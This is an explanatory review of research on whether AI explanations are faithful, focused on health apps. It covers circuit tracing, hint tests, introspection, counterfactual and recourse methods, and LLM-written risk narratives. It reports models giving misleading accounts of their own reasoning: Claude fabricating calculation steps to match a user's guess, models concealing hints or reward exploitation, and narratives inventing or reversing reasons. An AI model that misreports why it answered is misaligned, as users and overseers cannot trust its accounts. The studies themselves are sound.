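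These tests matter because the graph describes the substitute, which may not work as Claude does. Rudin's objection to explanations of black boxes applies here too. The LessWrong forum post *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem with a tiny network built by hand to solve a logic puzzle in two steps. A substitute of the same type gave the right output for all 16 possible inputs but skipped the middle step. Training penalised the substitute for each active component, and one early component that fed many later layers incurred a smaller penalty than several separate ones. The absence of a carrying step from Claude's graph is therefore weaker evidence than the suppression tests.

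The method also takes attention patterns as given. When Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it picked option B because B was marked internally as correct, but not how it recognised 1945 as the right year. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes, so a health app could not attach a trace like this to every answer.

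### Why the account and the calculation differ

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning, neither of which requires the explanation to match the calculation. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training texts, which describe carrying because that is how people add. It learned to add because training adjusted its internal numbers until its answers were right. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, notes that nobody programs the strategies a model learns this way, and that even the developers can't read them directly.

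A harder problem from the same research shows how a model's written steps can mislead. The user asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote out steps that looked like a calculation, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the written steps changed to arrive at the new one.

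The same thing could happen to someone who tells a chatbot that her headaches are probably migraines. The chatbot might agree and list good medical reasons for migraine without mentioning that her guess had influenced its answer, so she would mistake her own opinion for independent support.

### The hint test

Researchers can look for hidden influences of this kind without tracing the model's computation. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint's influence. The score is the share of switched answers whose explanations do so.

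*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the approach to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biases to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models followed these biases without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Their unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so length does not indicate faithfulness. In another experiment, models rewarded during training for exploiting hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

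Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The rate at which models admitted the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. When the hint was a user's suggestion, models admitted it only 53.9% of the time. This kind of hint matters most for someone who arrives with her own diagnosis.

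The improvement may be partly due to how it was measured. Young used three methods to judge whether explanations for the same 10,276 switched answers disclosed the hint, and the overall disclosure rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. When the hint was a user's suggestion, some of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

A keyword search found that the models acknowledged the hint in their working about 87.5% of the time, compared with about 28.6% in their final answers. Young takes this to mean that the models suppress the admission, though short answers may also leave things out. Either way, a user whose app shows only the final answer will usually not see the admission.

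Mentioning a hint does not by itself make an explanation faithful, because blaming a hint that had no effect is as unfaithful as hiding one that did. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity would make it more open about hints. On a set of hard science questions, only one model, Gemma-3 12B, became much more likely to mention them. The paper also warns that adding the pattern could draw a model's attention to a misleading hint, or lead it to mention one that had not affected its answer.

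The test also loses its value as models improve. A model that ignores hints never switches its answer, so the test never scores its explanations, however unfaithful they are about everything else. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this a vanishing signal and set out to replace the test.

### Can a model know why it answered?

Some researchers think that asking a model for its reasons is mistaken in principle. Herrewijnen and colleagues, crediting Sarkar (2024), argue that a model has no access to how it reached its answer. They add that asking for an explanation can change the answer, so the request may affect the reasoning it is meant to reveal. They would treat self-explanations as arguments for a person to assess, not as reports of how the model reached its answer. The addition example fits this view well.

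Mayne and colleagues reason that if an explanation truly describes how a model decides, someone who reads it should be better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. An explanation can improve these predictions without describing the model's internal steps.

One of their tasks asks a model whether a patient has heart disease, given features such as age, sex, type of chest pain and blood pressure. The model answers and explains itself. The researchers then take a second patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features, and another language model, the predictor, guesses what the first model will say about that patient. It guesses once knowing only the first answer, and once after also reading the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

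gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations have provided 9 of the 30 possible percentage points of improvement, for a score of 30%. Explanations that made every prediction correct would score 100%, and explanations that made predictions less accurate would score below zero.

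Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, with five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The gains were largest for predicting diabetes (42.8% on average) and smallest for moral dilemmas (6.0%).

These results don't yet show self-knowledge, because any sensible explanation might help a predictor. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one from a different family of model that had given the same answer.

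| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. The difference is statistically solid but small, since an outsider that knew only the question and the answer achieved about nine-tenths of the gain. Most of the explanations' usefulness therefore seems to come from general knowledge about how a sensible model would decide, as Herrewijnen and colleagues would expect. The remaining tenth is harder to reconcile with their stronger claim that models have no access at all to their own decisions.

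Herrewijnen and colleagues also object to tests that compare answers to altered questions, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and deleting a comma can change the result. Mayne and colleagues checked how much of the shortfall came from random variation between runs. A predictor that always picked Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached a gain of only 77.8%, but the model's explanations achieved 35.6%, so randomness accounts for some of the shortfall but leaves most of it unexplained.

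Some explanations also do harm that the averages don't show. Between about 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on into four men when swerving would have killed four women. Its explanation was that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. For breast cancer recurrence, explanations were 1.83 times as likely to mislead every predictor when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. The pneumonia and glucose models also went wrong on treatment, so patients have particular reason to be wary of a model's explanation of how treatment affects a prediction.

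This test would not have detected the false account of carrying. An observer already expects a competent model to add correctly, so no explanation could improve the prediction. This limitation is acceptable for most health decisions, because a user rarely needs to know the model's internal steps. She may well need to know whether the same symptoms would have led to different advice if she were ten years older.

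Other researchers look for self-knowledge inside the model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models can misdescribe how they calculate. It counts a report as introspection only if the report is accurate, depends on the internal state it describes, and draws on some internal recognition of that state rather than on the model's reading of its own output. In the best-known experiment, researchers added the pattern for a concept to a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude models sometimes did. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports such a change and where it says the change occurred.

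Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, offer the simpler reading that the model may detect only that something is odd. They added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any tampering with its internal activity. Four open-weight models often reported tampering anyway, even when told to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues could not run this check on the original Claude model, which was not available outside Anthropic. Even a model that passed would have shown only that it could notice a disturbance researchers had planted, not that it could tell which symptom decided a diagnosis.

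### Training models to describe themselves

If models explain badly because they were never trained to match their explanations to their decisions, such training might help. Training them to do the task better does not seem to be enough. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that training on correct answers often raised faithfulness scores by less than 0.01, or lowered them. Training on explanations built from the models' own predictions raised the larger models' scores by 0.09 to 0.29, depending on the style of explanation.

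Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used the hint test to train a model to predict its own answers. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, questions with hints, and recorded its answers when they removed each hint. They then trained a copy to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. Before training, the copy was exactly right 8.9% of the time, mostly because it nearly always predicted no change. After training, it was right 83.4% of the time on new questions. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to predict the same Qwen model, was right 58.1% of the time. Qwen's 25-point advantage in predicting itself is much larger than the one Mayne and colleagues found in untrained explanations.

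Training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so it may learn to describe its old behaviour rather than its current behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on quiz hints, judgements of users' behaviour, and refusals to answer. Where the old and new versions would behave differently, the trained model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time, respectively, although all the explanations it was trained on described the old version. This worked only when training also penalised the model for drifting far from its original answers. Without that penalty, the explanations fitted the old version better. In the quiz task, internal changes that shifted the trained model's answers also tended to shift its explanations in the same direction (a correlation of 0.89), so the two seem to share internal mechanisms.

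It is less clear how far these skills carry over. Li and colleagues also taught Llama-3.1-8B to describe what its internal components respond to. The model then described whole patterns of its own activity, which it had not trained on, about as well as it described new components of the kind it had trained on. It did worse at describing the differences between two patterns. The hint results come from new examples of the training task. Nobody has shown that a model trained to report the effect of "Hint: A" on a quiz answer will also report when a worried user's guess has swayed its medical advice.

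Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes settings developers must check such self-descriptions against more rigorous methods. A developer can test a single suspected influence directly by having the app remove the user's guess about migraines, ask the question again several times to allow for random variation, and compare the answers. If they match, the app could display, "The answer was the same when we left out your suggestion." This would describe something the app had observed, although the diagnosis could still be wrong.

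## What-if advice drawn from a risk score

A developer could check the user's guess about migraines by running the model again with that input changed, and the result can also serve as an explanation. A *counterfactual explanation* states which changes to the inputs would have changed the output, such as "If you did not smoke, your risk would be 8% instead of 12%." Such explanations suit health apps well because they are short, need no mathematics and sound like advice. But an explanation can describe the model accurately and still harm someone who follows it.

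### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these explanations for automated decisions such as loans. A bank might tell an applicant that it refused him on an income of £30,000 but would have accepted him on £45,000. To find such a statement, software looks for altered inputs, x′, that bring the model's output close to a chosen target, y′, while staying as close as possible to the person's real inputs, x:

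minimise λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, which stays fixed. The first term penalises missing the target, and the software raises λ until the output is close enough. The second term measures the size of the change:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how widely people differ on it. Dividing by it puts blood pressure and body weight on a comparable scale. This distance measure also favours solutions that change only a few features, which keeps the what-if sentence short.

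Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a network that predicted diabetes in women of Pima heritage from eight features. They looked for changes to each woman's features that would give her a risk score of about 0.5. For one woman, the change was to an insulin level of 154.3 two hours into a test. She has no direct way to set her insulin level, and the search tested only how the change would affect the network's score, not her actual risk of diabetes.

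Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that what-if statements "need not reflect reality". If someone trusts a stranger for being a Capricorn, the star sign explains the trust, although it has nothing to do with trustworthiness. They deliberately left out a causal model because accurate ones are hard to build and an explanation can be useful without one, for example by revealing an error in someone's records. But they also wanted explanations to help people get a better result next time. That aim makes sense for a loan, because the applicant gets the money if the decision changes, even if the bank's model is wrong, but lowering a patient's risk score does not in itself improve their health.

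### A lower score and a higher risk

Suppose a heart-risk score adds 4 points for each blood-pressure drug a person takes and 0.1 point for each unit of systolic pressure above 120. The score adds points for drugs because people who take them usually have an underlying disease that it does not record, which is another case of treatment confounding. Suppose also that the true risk is 3 points for having the disease, plus the same points for pressure. A user with the disease takes one drug and has a pressure of 130.

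| Situation | Score | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| Now: one drug, pressure 130 | 5 | 4 |
| What-if: no drug, pressure still 130 | 1 | 4 |
| She stops the drug and her pressure rises to 145 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| She keeps the drug and lowers her pressure to 120 in other ways | 4 | 3 |

"Without the drug, your score would be 1" is completely faithful to the model. The search would find a statement like this because lowering her pressure can't bring the score below 4. But the what-if holds her pressure at 130, and the drug keeps it there. If she stops taking the drug, her score will fall by half and she will seem to be improving, but her true risk will rise from 4 to 5.5.

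### Working out what an action would do

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) addresses the mistake of assuming that changing one feature leaves the others unchanged. *Recourse* means the actions a person can take to reverse an unfavourable decision. In the paper's example, a bank adds an applicant's salary to five times her savings and lends if the total reaches $225,000. She earns $75,000 and has saved $25,000. According to an ordinary counterfactual, she must raise her salary to $100,000 or her savings to $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 would be enough, because it would also add $3,000 to her savings.

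Their method, causal recourse, looks for the least costly action that changes the prediction once its downstream effects are included. It works out those effects in three steps, which can be applied to the blood-pressure example:

1. Infer the person's fixed circumstances from her data. If the drug lowers pressure by 15 and hers is 130, it would be 145 without the drug.
2. Make the change, by setting the number of drugs to zero.
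3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. Her pressure becomes 145 and her score 2.5.

Causal recourse would therefore correct the predicted score from 1 to 2.5. It could still recommend stopping the drug, because 2.5 is lower than 5 and the method is designed to lower the score, without taking her true risk into account.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, change the goal. They distinguish *acceptance*, a better prediction, from *improvement*, a better outcome in the real world. If a hospital admits only visitors whom a model rates as unlikely to have Covid, a visitor with a cough could get in by taking cough drops, but she would be just as infectious. Their method chooses the least costly action, a, for which

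P(good outcome | do(a), x) ≥ γ

where x is the person's data and γ is the confidence she wants. The term do(a) means that she actually takes the action. People who don't take the drug may have a low average risk because most of them never had the disease, but that says little about what would happen if *she* stopped.

They compared the methods on four simulated datasets, one of them inspired by a real Covid screening model, so no real person followed the advice. In the three datasets where people could change a prediction without changing the outcome, ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse produced improvement rates close to zero. The improvement-focused method reliably led to improvement, though its actions took more effort. Its advice also still led to a favorable prediction after the model was retrained, while the other methods' advice was unlikely to.

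All this requires knowledge that app developers seldom have. Karimi and colleagues need equations for how each feature affects the others, and they acknowledge that the true equations are rarely known. König and colleagues also need to know how the features affect the outcome. A diagram of what causes what can be enough, but *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) notes that it gives only average effects, which are less accurate for an individual. A drug that lowers pressure by 15 on average might lower one user's by 5. The diagram-based version also assumes that no unrecorded factor, such as the underlying disease in the blood-pressure example, influences both the action and the outcome.

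According to *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), existing methods typically aim only to change the model's prediction, without considering whether the recommended action is beneficial.

### How lay readers take a what-if

A developer might reply that a counterfactual only describes the model and that users needn't treat it as advice. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether users do treat it as advice. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The study covered nine factors, including some that plausibly raise pay, such as education, and some that do not, such as owning an office plant.

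One group learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. Another group also read a counterfactual for each factor, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. The second group was significantly more willing to recommend that Tom make the change to try to raise his salary. The counterfactuals did not significantly change how well people thought the factors *predicted* salary, so they seem to have specifically affected beliefs about causes.

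In a second experiment, Tešić and Hahn told participants that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes, which weakened the effect. The first experiment was about salaries. People may be more cautious about stopping a medicine than about buying a plant, and they may also know less about what a medicine does.

### What-if tools for diabetes and lifestyle

*Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (Bhattacharya, Stiglic and colleagues, 2023) describes a dashboard that predicts a person's risk of developing type 2 diabetes and suggests ways to lower it. Its model, a logistic regression trained on records from five Slovenian primary-care institutions, was right for 91% of test cases. Counterfactual software can suggest impossible changes, such as becoming 30 years younger, so the researchers allowed changes only to things a patient can influence, such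 as waist size and physical activity, and excluded absurd values. They also put the suggestions into everyday terms, so the dashboard recommends 30 minutes of exercise a day instead of "moderate activity".

It labels each suggestion easy or difficult and estimates how much it would reduce the predicted risk. A change in a measurement counts as easy if it is within 10% of the current value. By that rule, losing 9 kg would be "easy" for someone who weighs 90 kg, since body mass index falls in proportion to weight.

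The researchers interviewed 11 health professionals about an early version of the dashboard, then tested a working version online with 45 professionals and 51 people who already had diabetes. Of these patients, 45 could suggest suitable actions for a high-risk case, but 22 gave the right answer without an adequate reason. About two-thirds of the patients used the counterfactual recommendations for this task, and 48 were positive about using the dashboard. The dashboard shows how a change improves the prediction, although one professional liked it for letting patients "see how it improves their health". Another noticed that it lacked information about diet and medication. Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the suggested changes only against the model. They measured understanding, trust and motivation, but not whether anyone made the changes or became healthier.

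*Towards Transparent and Accurate Diabetes Prediction Using Machine Learning* (2025) presents a diabetes model's counterfactuals as recommendations for preventing and managing the disease. These include a lower body mass index, more physical activity and better "general health", although a person cannot simply decide to have better general health. The numbers given for these changes come from the model, not from people who made them.

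A Norwegian app shows users how much healthier they might feel if they changed their habits. Waaler, Bongo and colleagues (2024) describe it in *An individually adjusted approach for communicating epidemiological results on health and lifestyle*. They based it on surveys in the city of Tromsø, using the 22,335 people with complete data. Participants rated their own health, and the researchers put the ratings on a four-level scale from poor to excellent. The app asks about a user's habits and health, then lists goals, each beside a bar showing the predicted improvement.

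After adjustment for age, education, illness and other factors, people who exercised to exhaustion at least four times a week rated their health 0.64 levels higher than people who exercised gently less than once a week. Current smokers rated theirs only 0.12 levels lower than non-smokers. An app that ranks goals by these differences will put hard exercise far above giving up smoking. Waaler and colleagues suspect the smoking figure is too low, partly because the smokers who suffered the most harm were less likely to take part. The exercise figure may be too high, since people who already feel well find it easier to exercise to exhaustion.

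The researchers demonstrated the app on two fictional users and did not test its suggestions on real people. Waaler and colleagues say that their observational data cannot establish causes, and they call for randomised trials of whether such apps help people keep healthier habits. A more accurate label for the exercise bar would be "People like you who exercise hard four times a week rate their health higher. We don't know how much of the difference is due to exercise."

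### Partial remedies

The simplest safeguard is to bar what-ifs that change a treatment, so that the blood-pressure app could never suggest stopping the drug. But the score itself would still discourage treatment. Before the user started the drug, her pressure was 145, her score was 2.5 and her true risk was 5.5. When she started it, her score doubled to 5 while her true risk fell to 4. An app that displays her score over time would show her getting worse just as the treatment began to work.

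Removing the drug from the score would fix this, but the score would lose its only sign of the underlying disease and become less accurate for people who have it. König and colleagues argue more generally that features people can change without improving the outcome may still be highly predictive, so relying on them less can make the model worse.

Another rule is to suggest changes only to things that cause the outcome. The earlier paper *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König et al., 2021) shows that this leads to real improvement under certain assumptions. The rule would exclude cough drops, which have no effect on infection, but it would still allow advice to stop the blood-pressure drug, because the drug affects heart risk by lowering it. The rule fails here because the unrecorded disease reverses the direction of the drug's effect in the score.

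Limiting suggestions to actions that improved health in randomised trials would address the risk of recommending a change in the wrong direction, because a trial shows whether an action helped or harmed on average. Waaler and colleagues suggest something similar. The statistical model would point users towards a broad goal, such as better mental health, and the steps would come from other research, ideally research that had established causes. They have not tested this arrangement. Limiting suggestions in this way would also make them fewer and less personal, and one professional who tried the diabetes dashboard already found its recommendations too general.

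Trial evidence that an action works does not justify the number shown beside it either. Even if trials showed that exercise makes people feel healthier, the 0.64 would still be a difference between groups in a survey. The app would have to replace it with the average effect found in the trials or leave it out.

Advice chosen this way no longer explains the score. König and colleagues accept this. They argue that people who want to challenge a decision need an explanation that is true to the model, while people who want to act need one that is true to the underlying process. The blood-pressure app could give its user both explanations: "Your drug adds 4 points, more than any other item in your score, because people who take it often have heart disease. Stopping it could raise your risk. Lowering your blood pressure further, with your doctor's help, could reduce it."

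## Language models that put a risk score's explanation into plain words

A developer could write the blood-pressure app's message by hand because its score has only two features. A score with twenty features would need a different message for almost every user, so developers increasingly use a language model to turn the attributions into a short text, or *narrative*. This adds a third possible source of error. The risk model may have learned something false about medicine, the attributions may describe that model badly, and the narrative may misreport the attributions.

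### From a score to a paragraph

A hypothetical heart app uses twenty features to predict that a 64-year-old user has a 19% chance of a heart attack in the next ten years, compared with 8% for its average user. SHAP divides the 11-point difference among the features, and the app picks the three with the largest attributions, whether they raised or lowered the risk: her age (+7), her diagnosis of high blood pressure (−4) and her smoking (+3). The other seventeen add 5 points in total.

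The minus sign is another case of treatment confounding. In this app's records, people diagnosed with high blood pressure were on treatment, while many people without a diagnosis had undetected high blood pressure.

The app then puts the results into a prompt. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) uses a typical one. It explains what the model predicts and what an attribution means, lists the person's values beside typical values, and ranks the top three features. The language model must state the predicted probability, explain how each of the three features contributed, and tell the person what to do next, all in 250 words or fewer.

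Attributions don't show what to do next, so the language model has to supply the advice itself. When a bank's model rejected an applicant who wanted a 48-month loan, the narrative included advice to request a term closer to 18 months. A language model given the same instruction in a health app would produce what-if advice that nobody had checked.

Two earlier systems established this approach. Martens and colleagues had GPT-4 turn SHAP attributions into "SHAPstories". *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that general readers found these more convincing than the attributions alone in 93% of cases. Readers also understood the model's reasoning much better, but were no more likely to agree with its decisions. Explingo (Zytek and colleagues, 2024) added a second language model that grades each narrative for accuracy,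 completeness, fluency and conciseness.

### Checking a narrative against the attributions

A narrative is easier to check than a chatbot's account of its own reasoning, because the attributions provide an answer key. Van den Bulck and colleagues check three things about each top feature. *Value accuracy* is how often the narrative gives the person's value correctly, *sign accuracy* is how often it gives the right direction of influence, and *rank accuracy* is how often it puts the features in the right order of importance. Each has the same form:

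accuracy = features reported correctly / features for which the narrative gives that information

*Coverage* is the share of features that the narrative mentions at all. To calculate these scores, a second language model reads the narrative without seeing the attributions and fills in a form. Ordinary code then compares the form with the answer key. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 of these forms by hand and found that 94 were entirely correct.

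The heart app's narrative might read as follows.

| Feature | Attribution | Sentence in the narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Age 64 | +7 | "At 64, your age raised your risk the most." |
| High blood pressure | −4 | "Your high blood pressure came next and raised it further." |
| Smokes 10 a day | +3 | "Smoking 10 cigarettes a day also added to it." |

The explanation is perfect on values, ranks and coverage, but it gets only two of the three signs right. The language model learned in training that high blood pressure damages the heart, so it changed the sign of the blood pressure attribution to match.

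The resulting sentence is medically correct but misdescribes the score. A doctor would approve of it, and it is safer than "Your high blood pressure lowered your risk." But the 19% still reflects the 4-point subtraction and is probably too low for her, and the corrected sentence hides the only sign of the error. The Pittsburgh researchers noticed their asthma rule because their program printed it unaltered. A better narrative would say that the score counts high blood pressure as lowering her risk, that this probably reflects other people's treatment, and that her real risk may be above 19%.

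The accuracy formula also leaves out features with no stated direction, so a language model can improve its score by being vague about the feature that most needs explaining. If the narrative had said only that blood pressure "played a part", sign accuracy would have risen to two out of two.

### Plausible falsehoods

Van den Bulck and colleagues tested five language models on four non-medical datasets: German loan applications from the 1970s, Saudi employees, Portuguese secondary-school students and applicants to US law schools. They took 100 people from each dataset for whom a predictive model had given an unfavourable result, and had every language model explain each result.

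| Language model | Values correct | Signs correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Coverage of the top three features was at least 94% for every model. The two small models at the bottom of the table usually mentioned the right features and copied the right values, but they got the direction of a feature's effect wrong about a quarter of the time. In 86% of all sign errors, the narrative presented something that counted in the person's favour as a reason for the bad result. The small models did this with more than half of all favourable features, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements *plausible falsehoods* because they sound reasonable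 but contradict the attributions.

They identify two ways these errors arise. In one, the language model's expectations override the attribution, as in the heart app. Perhaps surprisingly, having one to five years of work experience counted in favour of every Saudi employee who had it. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that more experience goes with stability and commitment.

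In the other, the language model finds nothing that supports the bad result and invents a reason. For a third of the students, all three top features pointed towards passing. Ministral 14B and Mistral Large turned some of these features into risks. For example, they wrote that students who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini sometimes also changed the facts. It wrote that employees with outside job offers had received few, and that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role.

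The researchers assigned remedial classes to anyone with at least a 10% predicted chance of failing, so a student could be assigned them even when most of the evidence was reassuring. A health app that flags everyone above a 10% risk would create the same situation. For a user at 11%, the accurate explanation might be that nothing about her stands out and the cut-off is low. Asking a language model to explain why the app flagged her pushes it toward giving a more alarming reason.

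These errors affect some groups more than others. In the Saudi data, GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for the most important feature to only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. The gap arose because women more often had one to five years of experience, not because of gender itself. Explanations for young employees had the same problem, and changing the employees' stated age barely affected accuracy. In health data, surprising attributions often come from treatment, so patients under a doctor's care would probably receive reversed explanations more often than other patients.

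Paying for a better model removes most of these errors, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 25 times as much per word of output as GPT-4o mini and 75 times as much as Ministral 14B. A health app's developers may also prefer a small model that runs on their own servers, to avoid sending users' medical details to another company. Van den Bulck and colleagues point out that privacy then conflicts with faithfulness.

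### Two medical systems

Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, predicted which intensive-care patients with acute heart failure would die in hospital. They gave a language model the attributions, the patient's notes, entries from a standard medical vocabulary, and the usual danger thresholds for each measurement. For comparison, they also turned the attributions alone into text. A second language model rated both kinds of explanation from 0 to 1, over 30 regenerations.

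The narratives scored 0.793 for sensemaking, meaning how well an explanation helps a clinician form a picture of the patient, while the bare attributions scored 0.270. But the same judge rated the two almost equally faithful, at 0.761 for the narratives and 0.753 for the attributions. The narratives mentioned features that carried 94.2% of the total weight of the main attributions. On a stricter measure, which requires a feature's name, value and direction all to be right, they scored about 0.72. No clinicians or patients rated the explanations, although the researchers plan a study with clinicians.

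A sample narrative links the patient's low oxygen to fluid on the lungs and her kidney results to strain from the heart. These links make it read like a medical explanation rather than a table. They also add information about the patient that no attribution contains, since an attribution shows only that low oxygen raised the score, not why the oxygen was low. A doctor can check such claims at the bedside, but a lay user could not tell which parts came from the risk model.

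Chandrasekaran and colleagues used ordinary code to generate the lists of features, values and directions, so that the language model could not alter them before writing. They also gave the model strict rules, but it still added outside information. A small model sometimes reported that patients were receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two drugs that support a failing heart, when they were not.

Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, did ask lay people to rate the explanations. They trained a model to detect liver disease from blood tests, age and sex. Their software sends the model's SHAP charts to GPT-4o, along with plain names for the features, their meanings and the model's purpose. The developer can also set the language and specify whether the reader is an expert. Five lay people and two doctors rated three versions on a scale from 1 to 5.

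| Explanation | Lay people | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart only | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Chart with text from a simple prompt | 2.64 | 3.9 |
| Chart with text from the fuller prompt | 3.28 | 4.2 |

The chart alone was close to useless for the lay people, which is a strong argument for some kind of plain-language explanation. However, even the best version scored only a little above the middle of the scale, and seven people are too few to establish much. Lay people rated that version highest on the statement "I feel confident that I understood the model's reasoning" (3.8), but Dwiyanti and colleagues did not test whether they had understood it.

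The sample text explains that a high level of the enzyme GGT raised the patient's predicted risk, and adds that the level may be due to alcohol. Alcohol can raise GGT, but the model had no data on drinking, and the patients in its training data had hepatitis C, a viral infection. A user with hepatitis could wrongly conclude that the app had detected a drinking problem.

Lay readers may have trouble noticing inaccuracies in these explanations. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues compared a language model's answers with fixed templates in conversations about diabetes risk and loans. Lay raters judged the language model's answers more factually accurate than the templates, while experts judged them less accurate. Both groups had instructions to count any information from outside the conversation as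 an error, even if it was plausible. The result is suggestive at best, because there were only 20 raters and agreement about accuracy within each group was barely above chance.

### Sending the text back for correction

Code that compares a narrative with the attributions can also reject a bad narrative before anyone reads it. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a system of *agents*, language models with separate jobs that pass work to one another. The first agent writes a narrative about the four most important features. The second extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the narrative, and code compares these with the attributions. If any are wrong, the first agent receives a message naming the feature and the type of error, and tries again.

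One narrative about a student gave the wrong figure for how often he went out, reversed the effect of his weekend drinking, and swapped the order of two features. The basic system would flag all three errors but leave the writer to correct them. A fuller version adds a critic that looks up the right answers and explains how to fix the text.

He and Martens tried five designs with five language models on five datasets. The basic design with Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked best, cutting the number of unfaithful narratives by 90% in three rounds. Two designs also had an agent that gave feedback on how to smooth transitions and improve logic. Neither is among the designs He and Martens list as improving faithfulness with every language model, possibly because the extra revisions give the writing model more chances to change something that was right.

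A more basic limit for health apps is that the system treats the attributions as the truth. In the heart app, it would catch the reversed sign and send the narrative back until it was rewritten to state that high blood pressure had lowered the user's risk. The correction would make the message faithful to the attributions but more dangerous. Checks on rank, direction and value also miss an invented cause, such as alcohol, attached to a correctly reported feature.

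The medical knowledge that leads a language model to reverse an attribution's sign could instead help it flag a problem, as it did in GPT-6 Astra's audit of the stroke models. The app could hold back any message with an attribution that contradicts established medicine until a person has checked it.

### Well-liked text and no better decisions

Even a faithful narrative may not help people make better decisions. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, 320 people judged whether students would pass a class or whether people in census records earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw its reasons in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive wording. The reasons made no significant difference to accuracy. People who read neutral reasons followed the prediction significantly more often than those who saw the prediction alone, and much of the increase seems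 to have come when the prediction was wrong. GPT-4o was explaining its own predictions, not putting another model's attributions into words, but a reader of an app would see much the same kind of text.

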